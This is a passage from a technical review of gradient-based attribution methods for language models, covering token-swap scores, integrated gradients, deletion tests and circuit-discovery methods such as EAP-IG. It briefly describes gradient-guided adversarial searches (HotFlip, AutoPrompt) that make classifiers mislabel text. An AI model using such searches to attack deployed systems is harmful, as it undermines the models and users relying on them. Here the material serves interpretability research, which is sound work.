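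That study did not use transformers, but the curves from randomly initialised models provide an indirect test. Shattered gradients should make the output change erratically, whereas the median curves were nearly straight. A median over many pairs could hide irregularities in individual curves, but the output also changed smoothly across a two-dimensional slice through the activations of an untrained OLMo-7B. In these experiments, the abrupt changes appeared during training and separated broad flat regions, a pattern unlike white noise.

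## Gradients used to score and swap input tokens

Several years before attribution patching, researchers used gradients at the token embeddings to predict the effect of replacing one token with another and to rank the words of a text by importance. The predicted effects of swaps test Nanda's guess more directly, because they are linear estimates at the embedding itself. Importance scores are harder to judge, since many do not estimate the effect of any particular change.

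### The token-swap score

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, looked for small changes to a text that would make a classifier mislabel it. They estimated how each possible replacement would change the loss L, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is. For replacing token a with token b,

score(a → b) = (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and the gradient is the one at e_a. This is attribution patching at the embedding, except that b can be any token in the vocabulary instead of coming from a second prompt.

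Ebrahimi and colleagues write the score with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, and unlike a lookup, a multiplication has a derivative. The derivative of the loss with respect to entry b is e_b · ∇L, so both forms give the same score. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every replacement at every position, whereas computing the exact losses would take a forward pass for each replacement.

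The main classifier read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. The search kept the ten best sequences of changes so far, recomputed the gradient after each change, and could alter up to 10% of the characters. For more than 90% of the stories, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. An attack using random character changes did worse, so the score finds damaging swaps. This result doesn't show how close the scores were to the exact changes in loss.

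Ebrahimi and colleagues also swapped whole words in film reviews, but fooled the classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. They allowed only replacements close in meaning to the original word, so the low rate is weak evidence against the gradient score.

### Shortlists and exact checks

Later methods often use the score only to draw up a shortlist. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for a few extra tokens that would make a pretrained model perform a task, such as judging whether a review is positive. At each step, they scored the whole vocabulary as replacements for one of the extra tokens, ran the model on the k highest-scoring candidates (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), and kept the best. They left e_a out of the score because it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their order. With the resulting prompts, RoBERTa,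 a relative of BERT, classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt.

The exact check matters because choosing the highest estimates tends to select overestimates. Suppose the slope toward two candidates is 1 and curvature reduces the true gain by 0.3 times the square of the distance. A candidate at distance 1 has an estimated gain of 1 and a true gain of 0.7, while one at distance 3 has an estimated gain of 3 but a true gain of only 0.3. The score ranks the second candidate first, and running the model on both corrects the mistake. However, the check can't recover a good token that scored too low to reach the shortlist. AutoPrompt's success therefore shows that the shortlists contained useful tokens, which requires much less than ranking the vocabulary accurately.

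*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure in which the gradient "approximately ranks token swaps" and the exact loss is then computed for each sampled candidate. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that activates a chosen feature of a language model, notes that the procedure assumes the gradient can predict the effect of a discrete swap. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that models handle abnormally, restricts each search to a small neighbourhood of tokens to keep the Taylor estimate accurate. Some methods skip the exact loss computation. The one described in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) makes the swap with the highest score.

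*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) alters words in training texts so that models learn little from them. It compares estimated and exact changes in loss in three examples from an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained on film reviews.

| State of the LSTM | Loss before | Loss after | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
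| Trained, first example | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained, second example | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates have the right sign, as the paper reports they generally do, but they are too small by factors of roughly 25, 306 and 11. A standard LSTM has no LayerNorm or attention softmax, so errors this large can occur without either. It does contain sigmoid and tanh functions, which can saturate.

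Three examples are too few to tell whether the score ranks replacements correctly. A much better test of Nanda's guess would be to run GPT-2 with each of the 50,257 possible tokens at one position in a prompt, then correlate the tokens' true effects with their scores. The compute is manageable for short prompts.

Linear estimates were more accurate in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), which tested a different kind of change. The experiment multiplied one token's residual stream vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 1 − ε and measured the fall in the log probability of the answer. If the model were linear, the fall would be ε times the vector's gradient × input score. Over eight chains of reasoning on maths problems, the median fall was within about 10% of this prediction, counting only the quarter of cases with the largest effects. This is evidence against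 a general failure of linear estimates for whole residual stream vectors. But the median could be close to the prediction even if many individual estimates were far too high or too low. The figure also pools different layers, and the experiment only shrank vectors, whereas swapping a token changes their direction.

### Sampling text with gradients

Text samplers use the same gradients to draw random texts that meet some condition, such as fluent sentences with a positive tone. An energy function U assigns low values to suitable texts, and the sampler should produce each text with probability proportional to exp(−U). Each step of Langevin sampling follows the gradient toward lower energy and adds random noise. The method needs a continuous space, which the embeddings provide.

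The resulting vectors rarely match real tokens, so MuCoLa, the sampler in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), moves to the nearest real embeddings after each step. Without this projection, most of the low-energy solutions in preliminary experiments were garbled text. Marro and colleagues did find sensible outputs at points between "apples" and "bananas", but those points lay on a line between two related words, whereas a sampler can follow the gradient anywhere in the embedding space.

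*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini et al., 2023) shows that MuCoLa still doesn't sample from the intended distribution. One reason is that gradients at the tokens don't determine the tokens' energies. If the tokens lie at the integers on a line, adding c(e − sin(2πe)/(2π)) to the energy at each point e changes the energy difference between neighbouring tokens by c, but leaves the slope at every token the same. A sampler that uses only those slopes would behave identically with both energies, although the correct distributions differ.

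In a toy model made of a ring of tokens, each either −1 or +1, MuCoLa came close to the correct distribution for some step sizes but never matched it. However, the toy energy is linear in each token when the others stay fixed, so the swap score for any single token is exact. The failure must come from other features of the sampler, such as changing several neighbouring tokens at once, and it isn't evidence that single swaps are hard to predict.

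Du and colleagues instead choose among real tokens by giving each a Gaussian score around the point that the gradient step reaches. Expanding the square shows that the logarithm of the probability of proposing b in place of a is, up to a constant,

−½ (e_b − e_a) · ∇U − |e_b − e_a|²/(2α)

where α is the step size. The first term is the swap score and the second penalises distant tokens. The sampler then computes the true energies and uses them to accept or reject the proposal, which corrects the distribution even if the scores are inaccurate. In their experiments, samplers with this correction generally produced more fluent text and met the conditions better.

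Gradients can still make such samplers converge much faster, as in earlier work cited by *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022). As with AutoPrompt's shortlists, this requires only that the gradient favour good swaps more often than chance would.

### Planted shortcuts

To test importance scores, researchers need to know which words mattered to the model. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, therefore trained models to rely on planted tokens. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled these copies by a rule. In the simplest rule, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In a second, the token counted only if another special token was present. In a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

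They mixed these examples into three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, making each 20% larger. BERT and LSTM models trained on the mixtures scored at least 99.7% on test texts labelled by the rules. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the planted tokens must have determined the other models' answers.

Each importance method then ranked the tokens in the test texts. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top one or two tokens, depending on how many tokens the rule used. The table averages the reported precision over the nine combinations of dataset and rule.

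| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, from a mask or unknown token | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

LIME uses no gradients. It masks random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

Small choices greatly changed the results. The first two rows differ only in how they reduce the same gradient to one number. Integrated gradients on BERT averaged 0.65 when the path started from mask tokens but 0.36 when it started from padding tokens. For the LSTM, gradient × input had perfect precision on the single-token rule but only 0.35 on the second rule in the longer film reviews.

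Normalisation may explain two of BERT's low scores. BERT's first LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of an embedding has no effect, and the entries of the gradient must sum to zero. If Bastings and colleagues took the gradient before this step, the average of its entries contained only rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, but their signs are close to random, so the planted token would come first a little less than half the time. This fits the reported precision on the single-token rule, which was 0.41 in all three datasets. The same LayerNorm also makes gradient × input a poor measure of a word's own contribution, as described earlier.

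Using probabilities instead of logits made almost no difference to the simple gradient methods. With two labels, the probability is a sigmoid of the logit, so switching to probabilities multiplies the gradient of every token in a text by the same positive factor. Saturation of the sigmoid can shrink all the scores without changing their order.

The gradient norm's near-perfect result on BERT shows that local sensitivity can identify decisive tokens even though it doesn't estimate the effect of removing them. But the planted tokens were new to BERT and had no pretrained embeddings. If their embeddings were unusually short, normalisation would have increased their gradients, because its derivative is proportional to 1/|v|. The gradient norm might then be worse at finding ordinary words. The rules were also simpler than most of what language models compute.

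### Jacobian Scopes

A 2026 method applies gradient norms to generative language models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how a small change to the embedding x_t of token t moves the final hidden state y, the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits. The Jacobian J_t contains the derivative of each entry of y with respect to each entry of x_t. For a chosen direction v,

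influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

One backward pass gives this score for every token in the prompt. The method has three versions, which differ in v:

- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a particular token, which makes the score the gradient norm of that token's logit.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. It measures influence on the length of y, which controls how sharply the output probabilities peak.
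- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the output distribution most.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence has zero gradient before any change, so Fisher Scope starts from its second derivative. This is exactly J_tᵀFJ_t, because the term containing the network's curvature is multiplied by the divergence's slope with respect to y, which is zero. The matrix F depends only on the output probabilities and the unembedding matrix. Fisher Scope keeps only the main direction of F, which accounted for about 37% of its total on average in Llama-3.2 1B. Using 256 directions improved the test results only slightly. The expression J_tᵀFJ_t is exact for infinitesimal changes, but it doesn't remove the error for a whole-token swap.

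Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log probability of the correct next token fell. They used two datasets, LAMBADA, which contains passages whose last word is predictable only from the wider context, and a set of German-to-English translations.

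The best Scope beat the better of integrated gradients and input × gradient by a statistically significant margin in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Of the remaining two comparisons, one was inconclusive and integrated gradients did better in the other. The margins were often small. On LAMBADA with Llama-3.2 1B, the average change in log probability was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28 for input × gradient and −0.26 for random tokens. This version of input × gradient multiplies the input and gradient entry by entry and takes the length of the resulting vector, so positive and negative entries can't cancel as they can in the sum that Bastings and colleagues used.

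Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well even though they ignore which token is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. Another possibility is that zeroing these tokens disrupts the model generally, which would lower the probability of the correct token along with other sensible ones.

### Sensitivity and removal

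One defence of the gradient norm is that it correctly measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and the mistake is to read it as the effect of removing a word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their attributions as local and linearised.

This defence is sound for gradient norms, but it doesn't cover methods meant to estimate the effect of removing a token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides the reward for a model's whole response among its tokens. It defines each token's share by the effect of substituting that token. Measuring this directly would take one forward pass per token, so the paper approximates it with the gradient times the difference between the token's embedding and a reference embedding. This approximation has to hold over a large step, and running the skipped forward passes would show how accurate it is.

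The defence also doesn't establish how useful sensitivity to tiny changes is. The steepest direction may not lead toward any real token, and even closely related tokens in GPT-2 Small seem to be about one embedding length apart. Ebrahimi and colleagues' character-swapping attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts against an ordinary classifier, 87.4% against one trained to resist small changes to the embeddings, and 69.3% against one trained on real character swaps. The last classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of swap the attack used. Even so, training against small embedding changes gave limited protection against real character swaps.

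A norm also can't show whether a token supports an output or opposes it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) needed this distinction in *GRAINS* to steer models toward preferred answers. They used signed scores from integrated gradients because they expected plain gradients to saturate. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the most negative tokens increased the preference for the better answer, while removing the most positive ones reduced it. This suggests that the most extreme scores have the right sign, but it doesn't show that the scores' exact sizes are right.

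### Problems with deletion tests

Deletion tests are also flawed, because a prompt containing zero vectors is unlike anything the model saw in training. A fall in probability may reflect the missing word, the unfamiliar replacement, or both.

Zero is an especially odd choice for models such as Llama, which add no position vector to the embedding. Halving an embedding barely changes the input to the first attention block, because normalisation restores the length. The block's input shrinks towards zero only when the embedding is already close to zero. A gradient at the original embedding can't reflect this sudden change at the end of the step to zero.

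Liu and colleagues repeated their test with padding tokens instead of zero vectors. The table shows the average change in log probability on LAMBADA for random tokens and for the best Scope.

| Model | Random, zeros | Best Scope, zeros | Random, padding | Best Scope, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.32 | −0.41 | −1.69 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.17 | −0.34 | −1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.86 | −0.51 | −2.34 |
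| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.55 | −0.54 | −2.24 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −1.67 | −0.63 | −0.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.81 | −0.25 | −0.54 |

A Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations with padding, which Liu and colleagues take as support for their main conclusion. But in Gemma-3 1B, the advantage over random deletion fell from 1.25 to 0.18, and all the gradient methods scored between −0.80 and −0.81. Much of the apparent success on Gemma therefore depended on the replacement vector. In the Llama and Qwen models, the advantage grew, so the result there doesn't depend on zero vectors.

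Deleting up to 20% of the tokens at once also tests their joint effect, so a method could do well by ranking two redundant mentions of a name highly, even though neither has a large effect by itself.

Replacing words with other real words avoids artificial vectors. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures sensitivity to a token by swapping it for its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and comparing the meanings of outputs sampled before and after the swap. The method needs no gradients, but it requires many model runs per token. The swaps can also produce ungrammatical text, though every input still consists of tokens the model was trained on.

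## Averaging gradients along a path

A gradient taken at one end of a step can miss changes further along it, such as a jump between two plateaus. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at points along the whole step. If only one token's embedding changes, this gives the step's exact effect on the output, even though the points in between match no word. When several tokens' embeddings change together, only the sum of their attributions is exact.

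### Definition and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, define the method for any smooth path between a baseline and the actual input. In the notation of attribution patching, a straight path runs from a to a + δ, and the score of entry i of the activation is

IGᵢ = δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ(a + tδ) dt

By the chain rule, M(a + tδ) changes with t at the rate ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, so the scores add up to

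∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt = M(a + δ) − M(a)

which is the true effect. Researchers call this property completeness. It holds for curved paths too, as long as the metric has no jumps.

For M(a) = a² and a step from 1 to 4, the gradient at 1 + 3t is 2 + 6t, which averages 5 as t goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying this average by the step size of 3 gives 15, the true effect. For a step from 1 to −1, the positive and negative gradients cancel, so the integral is zero, which is also the true effect.

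In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points. The table compares some choices of points for a² and for a sigmoid that starts and ends on a plateau. The five points are evenly spaced and include the end of the step but not its start.

| Gradients used | a² from 1 to 4 | Sigmoid from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start only | 6 | 0.030 |
| Both ends | 15 | 0.030 |
| Five points | 16.8 | 0.984 |
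| True effect | 15 | 0.995 |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends of a step gives the exact change in any metric that is quadratic along the step. On the sigmoid, this average is no better than a single gradient because the curve is flat at both ends, but averaging the gradients at five points along the step comes within about 1% of the true change.

### Scaling embeddings toward zero

Sundararajan and colleagues developed the method because they found saturation in trained networks. They multiplied the pixels of 30 images by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 and recorded an image classifier's score for its top class. The score flattened for every image, in most cases by the time the factor reached about 0.2. The values before the output softmax also flattened.

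They then tried an LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. They took the first ten words from each of 20 passages, scaled all ten embeddings up by the same factor, and recorded the probability of the next word as the factor increased. For all but one passage, the probability began near zero, varied in the middle, and had leveled off by the time the embeddings reached full size.

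In one example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient scores of the four words were between −0.0021 and 0.0054, and the score for "more" was slightly negative. Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.6609, and its scores for the four words added up to 0.5322. A softmax is close to its steepest when the probability is near one half, so the flatness in this example probably came from the LSTM itself.

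Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that gradients saturate only after a network has learned the relevant features well. The curves that Janiak and colleagues measured in transformers fit this idea. They were nearly straight before training and grew steeper in the middle during training.

A zero baseline causes problems in models that normalise, which this LSTM presumably did not. Suppose a vector x affects the output only through normalisation, with the variance of 0.01 and the constant ε = 10⁻¹² used in an earlier example. As x grows from zero, its normalised version reaches more than 99% of its final length within the first ten-thousandth of the path. Gradients sampled at evenly spaced points would miss nearly the whole effect, so the scores would add up to much less than the actual change in output. Comparing the two would reveal the error. A path between two real tokens avoids the problem.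 If their embeddings have length R and a cosine similarity of 0.225, the vector never becomes shorter than about 0.78R along the path.

### One token or several

If only one embedding changes, the integral of the gradient along the path equals the true effect, however the model behaves between the two endpoints. For example, the slope of g(e) = e + sin(2πe) is about 7.3 times too steep at every token, but between tokens 2 and 3 the sine's contributions cancel and the integral is exactly 1, which is the true effect. The discreteness of tokens therefore doesn't invalidate integrated gradients for a single swap. If the metric bends rapidly along the path, approximating the integral only requires more points.

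The exact answer has little practical use, however, because two forward passes already give the true effect at the embedding. Elsewhere in the network, activation patching needs one extra forward pass per component, while integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at every point on the path. Averaging gradients saves computation only when many components share the same path, and sharing a path changes what the scores mean.

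In the earlier metric M = ab, a and b now represent two tokens. The table shows how the total effect of adding both is divided.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a first, then b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b first, then a | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline also matters. If the path starts at (1, 0), only b changes, so b receives the whole effect. Removing either token from the full input lowers the output by 1, but none of these divisions assigns 1 to both. The straight path treats the two tokens symmetrically. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that economists use the same rule, called Aumann–Shapley, to share a project's cost among its users. They also acknowledge that scores for separate inputs can't represent an interaction between them.

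The same applies inside the network. When Marks and colleagues move all the features of one layer together, the scores add up to the effect of changing the whole layer, but a single feature's score may differ from the effect of patching that feature alone.

### Paths that stay close to real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that a straight path passes through vectors unlike any the model was trained on, where its gradients may be misleading. Completeness ensures that the attributions still add up to the correct total, but unusual gradients could still distort how that total is divided among words.

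They measure the problem with the word-approximation error, which is the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. To reduce it, they build a path from each word to a padding token as follows:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary and choose one as an anchor.
2. Keep each entry of the anchor that lies between the corresponding entries of the current word and the padding token. Replace the others with values a small fraction of the way from the current word to the padding token.
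3. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.

One version, Greedy, chooses the anchor that step 2 moves the least. The other, MaxCount, chooses the anchor with the most entries already in range.

Sanyal and Ren tested both on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. They replaced the top-scoring 20% of words with padding and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the predicted class's probability changed. A more negative number means the method found more influential words. Each cell shows the result for the straight path, then for the better of the two new versions.

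| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | −0.950, −1.259 | −0.738, −0.826 | −0.670, −0.879 |
| IMDB | −0.446, −0.878 | −0.733, −0.683 | −0.641, −1.152 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424, −0.501 | −0.368, −0.393 | −0.789, −1.056 |

With natural logarithms, the first cell means that deletion cut the probability to about 39% of its original value with the straight path and 28% with the new one. People who compared the explanations for 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred the new method, but their preference shows how convincing the explanations were, not how accurate.

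The gains are real, but they don't show that the straight path did worse because its points don't match real words. For RoBERTa on IMDB, Greedy and MaxCount both brought the path closer to real words but scored worse than the straight path. For BERT, MaxCount stayed closer to words than Greedy on all three datasets, yet Greedy had the better deletion score each time. Sanyal and Ren report an average correlation of 0.32 between the word-approximation error and the deletion score, and say they can't tell whether the relationship is causal. Eight of their nine correlations can be reproduced from only three points, one for each path method, so the average is weak evidence.

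Sanyal and Ren also tried choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On DistilBERT, this gave about 90% of the improvement on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. They take this as evidence that staying close to words helps. But step 2 would change most of a random anchor's entries. If the entries of all three vectors were independent draws from the same distribution, only a third of the anchor's entries would fall in range, and the resulting point would be a mixture of several words. The results could also mean that almost any bent path does better on this test.

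More accurate integration may not improve the deletion score either. When Sanyal and Ren inserted extra points along an existing path for DistilBERT on SST2, the gap between the sum of the attribution scores and the change in the model's output fell from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the deletion score became slightly worse, from −1.259 to −1.181.

### Uniform spacing and a new baseline

A path that moves between neighbouring words can stray far from both endpoints. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) therefore first place evenly spaced points on the straight line, then look for an anchor word near each one. They also use the mask token instead of the padding token as the baseline, because it usually gives a model output closer to zero. The output was 0.08 for 50 mask tokens and 0.69 for 50 padding tokens.

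The new method had the best deletion score for both DistilBERT and BERT on all three review datasets. For DistilBERT on SST2, it scored −1.653, against −1.229 for the earlier discretised method and −0.950 for the straight path. The differences were small on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Deleting the top-scoring half of the tokens reduced BERT's output for the start of the answer by 0.742 with the new method and 0.732 with the straight path.

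The path and the baseline changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone. The straight-path figure of −0.950 is the same as Sanyal and Ren's, so it presumably comes from a padding baseline. Changing the baseline alone could have a large effect, since Bastings and colleagues found much higher precision on BERT when they switched from padding to mask tokens and kept the path straight.

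Sinha Roy and Kundu also checked completeness. On the review datasets, the sum of the uniform method's scores differed from the actual change in output by a median of 15% to 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for the earlier discretised method. An exact integral would have no error, so both methods lose much of the completeness that makes integrated gradients attractive. The figures also conflict with those of Sanyal and Ren, who report an error below 4% for DistilBERT on SST2 with the same doubling of points, where Sinha Roy and Kundu report 33%. The two papers may have used different settings or computed the error differently.

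### Moving one word at a time

Sequential Integrated Gradients scores each word by moving only that word's embedding, from a mask token's embedding to its real value, while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The moving embedding still passes through points that match no word.

When only one word's embedding changes along the path, completeness applies to each word separately. The attributions to the entries of that embedding sum to the change in output when the word replaces the mask. A single forward pass with the word masked gives the same number, so the method uses many passes to approximate an ordinary deletion test. The words' scores also no longer add up to the effect of the whole sentence.

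In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared Sequential Integrated Gradients with the ordinary method on a model derived from RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. They used tweets about COVID-19, film reviews, personal stories about verbal abuse and very short tweets. The sequential method took about ten times as long (4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45), and it was better at finding influential words only in texts of up to ten tokens. Deleting 20% of a text that short removes at most two tokens, which is close to the single-word deletion that the sequential scores measure. In longer texts the test removes many words at once, and effects measured one at a time may not predict their joint effect. For the longer texts, the team also used only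 50 points per path for the sequential method, compared with 300 for the ordinary one.

The choice of baseline had little effect in their tests, but the mask token was consistently worse than the three other options: zero, padding and the average embedding. This contradicts Sinha Roy and Kundu's recommendation, so the best baseline seems to depend on the model. Using more than 50 points hardly changed which words the method ranked highest, although Aghababaei and colleagues needed about 300 for the scores to add up reliably.

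### Blended prompts and circuits

Researchers who study circuits use the same averaging to find important connections. An edge links the output of one component u to the input of a later component v. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, embeddings and output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying the difference in u's output between the two prompts by the gradient of the loss at v's input.

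Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with true effects in a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. They interpret the slope to mean that the estimates were about twice too large. But with this R², that slope means the estimates and the true effects were spread about equally widely, so the main problem was scatter. For one badly overestimated edge, they moved the activation gradually between its two values. The metric rose at first and then bent away from the straight line the gradient predicted.

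Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients at v's input. It then multiplies this average by the difference in u's output, as EAP does. All the edges share the five runs, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of layers, as it does for the activation-based method of Marks and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well.

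An EAP-IG score is generally not a path integral for its edge, because u's output may not move in a straight line as the prompts blend, and every other component moves too. The embeddings do move in a straight line, and the gradient at an embedding is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs that read it directly. With enough blends, the scores of all the edges leaving the embeddings therefore add up to the full difference in loss between the two prompts. Plain EAP doesn't guarantee this, and it can give all these edges scores near zero if the clean prompt lies on a plateau.

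Something like this may have happened in one of their experiments on GPT-2 Small. They judged circuits by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. On subject–verb agreement, circuits from plain EAP were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges. One important reason was that EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0, which EAP-IG and activation patching both scored highly. This is direct evidence that a single gradient can fail at the embedding, but it shows only that the edge ranked too low, not how far off its estimate was. The metric was a difference in probabilities, so the output softmax may have contributed to the failure.

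On the six tasks tested, EAP-IG circuits were about as faithful as EAP circuits or more so. On indirect object identification, both levelled off near 0.6, while circuits based on activation patching quickly passed 0.8. The gap was large on subject–verb agreement and on naming a word's category.

EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's, although its estimates were not uniformly better. Its average error was smaller, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better on roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most to a circuit.

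Hanna and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. It uses no blends, so the model receives only real words. Comparing it with EAP-IG helps separate the benefit of a second gradient from the benefit of a path. EAP-IG did better on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement. On the other five, the gradient from the far end of the step was enough, and the off-vocabulary points in between brought no clear benefit or harm. The exception would fit a metric that is flat at both ends and steep between them, as in the sigmoid example.

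### Avoiding flat stretches

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that EAP-IG's straight path wastes gradients on saturated regions. For one edge in the indirect object task, they found gradients near zero over the first and last fifth of the path. Their method instead starts at the clean activation and repeatedly takes a step that brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. It then averages the gradients at the points along this path and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

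The table gives their results for GPT-2 Small, with circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges, or about 800.

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect objects | Faithfulness, year ranges | Time, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The improvement on indirect objects is substantial, but the argument about saturation is doubtful. Flat stretches cause no error in a path integral, because the output doesn't change there and they should contribute zero. Suppose a metric is flat for the first and last fifth of a step and rises steadily by 1 in between. Its slope in the middle is 5/3, and its average slope over the whole step is 1, the true effect. Averaging only over the steep part would overstate the effect by 67%.

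EAP-GP also loses completeness, because it multiplies gradients from a curved path by a straight-line difference. Its steps have a fixed length, and the procedure doesn't ensure that the last one reaches the corrupted activation. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradients near the end of the path. Their tests measured how faithful the circuits were and how much they overlapped with circuits that researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, the overlap was similar for all three methods, so the higher faithfulness of EAP-GP's circuits doesn't establish that it estimates edge effects more accurately.

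### Consistency between examples and methods

Circuits found by averaging gradients also vary between examples, especially when the components are small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied EAP-IG to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, selecting the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples. Heads and MLPs that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits made up a median of 88.6% of each circuit. For individual MLP neurons, the figure was 3.9%. This variation need not be an error, since a model may use different neurons for different examples.

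Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path, with relevance patching, which instead changes the rules of the backward pass. On the same examples, the two methods' scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Li and Subramani also found that deleting either method's circuits usually reduced accuracy more than deleting a random set of components of the same size, so both methods identify components that matter. The low overlap means that at least one method also misses many components that matter.

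## Other corrections, and when to patch directly

Averaging gradients along a path takes several passes through the model. Other methods change the rules of a single backward pass, add a term for curvature, or use a few exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on heads and neurons, usually pooling all layers, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work at the embedding or MLP 0. Exact patching of those two components takes so little compute that a correction is rarely necessary.

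### Relevance propagation

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, adapts an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. That technique works backward from the output, dividing each number's score among the inputs that produced it so that the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the rules for Llama 3 models. The forward pass stays as it is, but the backward pass differs from an ordinary one in four ways:

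- **Normalisation:** It freezes the normalisation factor, as described earlier.
- **Attention:** It freezes the attention weights, which turns attention into a fixed weighted sum of values.
- **Activation function:** Llama's MLPs use SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The backward pass freezes that number.
- **Products:** Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of computed numbers. The backward pass halves the gradient of each.

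For a product uv, gradient × input gives u and v a score of uv each, which adds up to 2uv. Halving the gradients gives each factor a score of uv/2, so the total stays at uv.

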